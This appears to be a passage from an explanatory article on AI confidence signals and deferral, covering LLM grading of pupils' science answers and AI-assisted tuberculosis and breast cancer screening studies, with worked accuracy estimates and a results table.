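When a system advises people, the AUROC and ECE of its internal confidence signal measure only the information it could give users about whether its answers are right. A developer can also compute both metrics from users' own ratings of how likely each answer is to be right. If the model's AUROC is 0.80 and the users' is 0.60, improving how the system words its confidence will probably help more than improving the signal.

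### Grading school answers

Many studies of deferral to people have no human participants. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, had gpt-oss-20b mark pupils' answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. The model agreed with the human marks on 70.4% of the answers. Withholding the 40% with the lowest confidence raised agreement to about 90% on the rest. The best signal combined the model's confidence with a measure of how often people had given different marks to similar answers.

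These two numbers allow a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on the grades it withheld. Out of 100 answers, the model graded about 70 correctly, and about 54 of those are among the 60 it kept. That leaves about 16 correct grades among the 40 withheld, an accuracy of 41%. Because there are only two possible marks, reversing the withheld grades would make 59% of them correct. A human grader therefore has to beat 59%, rather than the model's 41%, to justify the cost.

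A teacher who matched the reference marks on 80% of the withheld answers would bring the total to 86%, and one who matched them all would bring it to 94%. The lower figure may be more realistic, because the signal selects answers whose marks are inconsistent. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied a similar problem with label noise, where the deferred inputs are ones that nobody can judge reliably. Testing real graders on the withheld answers would show which figure is closer.

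### Tuberculosis and breast cancer screening

Medical studies have better data on the second decision-maker, because hospitals keep records of what doctors decided. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) uses such records to build CoDoC, a system that chooses between an AI model's verdict and a clinician's. CoDoC learns for which AI scores the clinician is more reliable, using past cases that include an AI score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis. It therefore fits the rule that compares $p_1$ with $p_2$ to data.

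On British breast screening records, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists with arbitration, and missed cancers at the same rate. It would also have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI models.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) simulated a similar system on German records. The AI model decided the scans on which it was confident, whether normal or suspicious, and referred the others to a radiologist. On data from two screening sites not used to develop it, the model alone found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, which was worse than the average radiologist. The combined system, in which the model decided 63% of the scans, beat the radiologist by 2.6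 percentage points on cancers found and 1.0 on healthy women cleared, which shows that a model can be worse than a radiologist overall but better on the scans it decides.

Both studies are retrospective, so they cannot measure how deferral might change the radiologists' judgments. The radiologists had read every scan, mostly normal ones, without knowing about any deferral. In a real system they would see fewer and more difficult scans, and might become more alert or more inclined to suspect cancer.

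*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports PRAIM, a German study of radiologists using an AI system in routine screening. The system marked scans it classified as clearly normal, and prompted a second look if a radiologist was about to clear a scan it had classified as highly suspicious. Radiologists still made every decision, so this was advice at two thresholds rather than full deferral.

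| | With AI support | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 202,355 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for further tests per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI support, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. The radiologists chose whether to use the system, so the two groups of scans may have differed in ways the analysis could not fully correct for.

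None of the three clinical studies compares error-detection AUROC with calibration error for choosing a signal. Leibig and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.982 on the scans that the AI model decided, but this measures how well the model separates cancers from normal scans, not how well its scores identify its errors. CoDoC indirectly supports ranking over calibration, since it learns what each score means from labelled cases and so does not need the scores to be probabilities. PRAIM tested one system at one pair of thresholds, and its results would look the same whichever metric its developers had used to select the signal.
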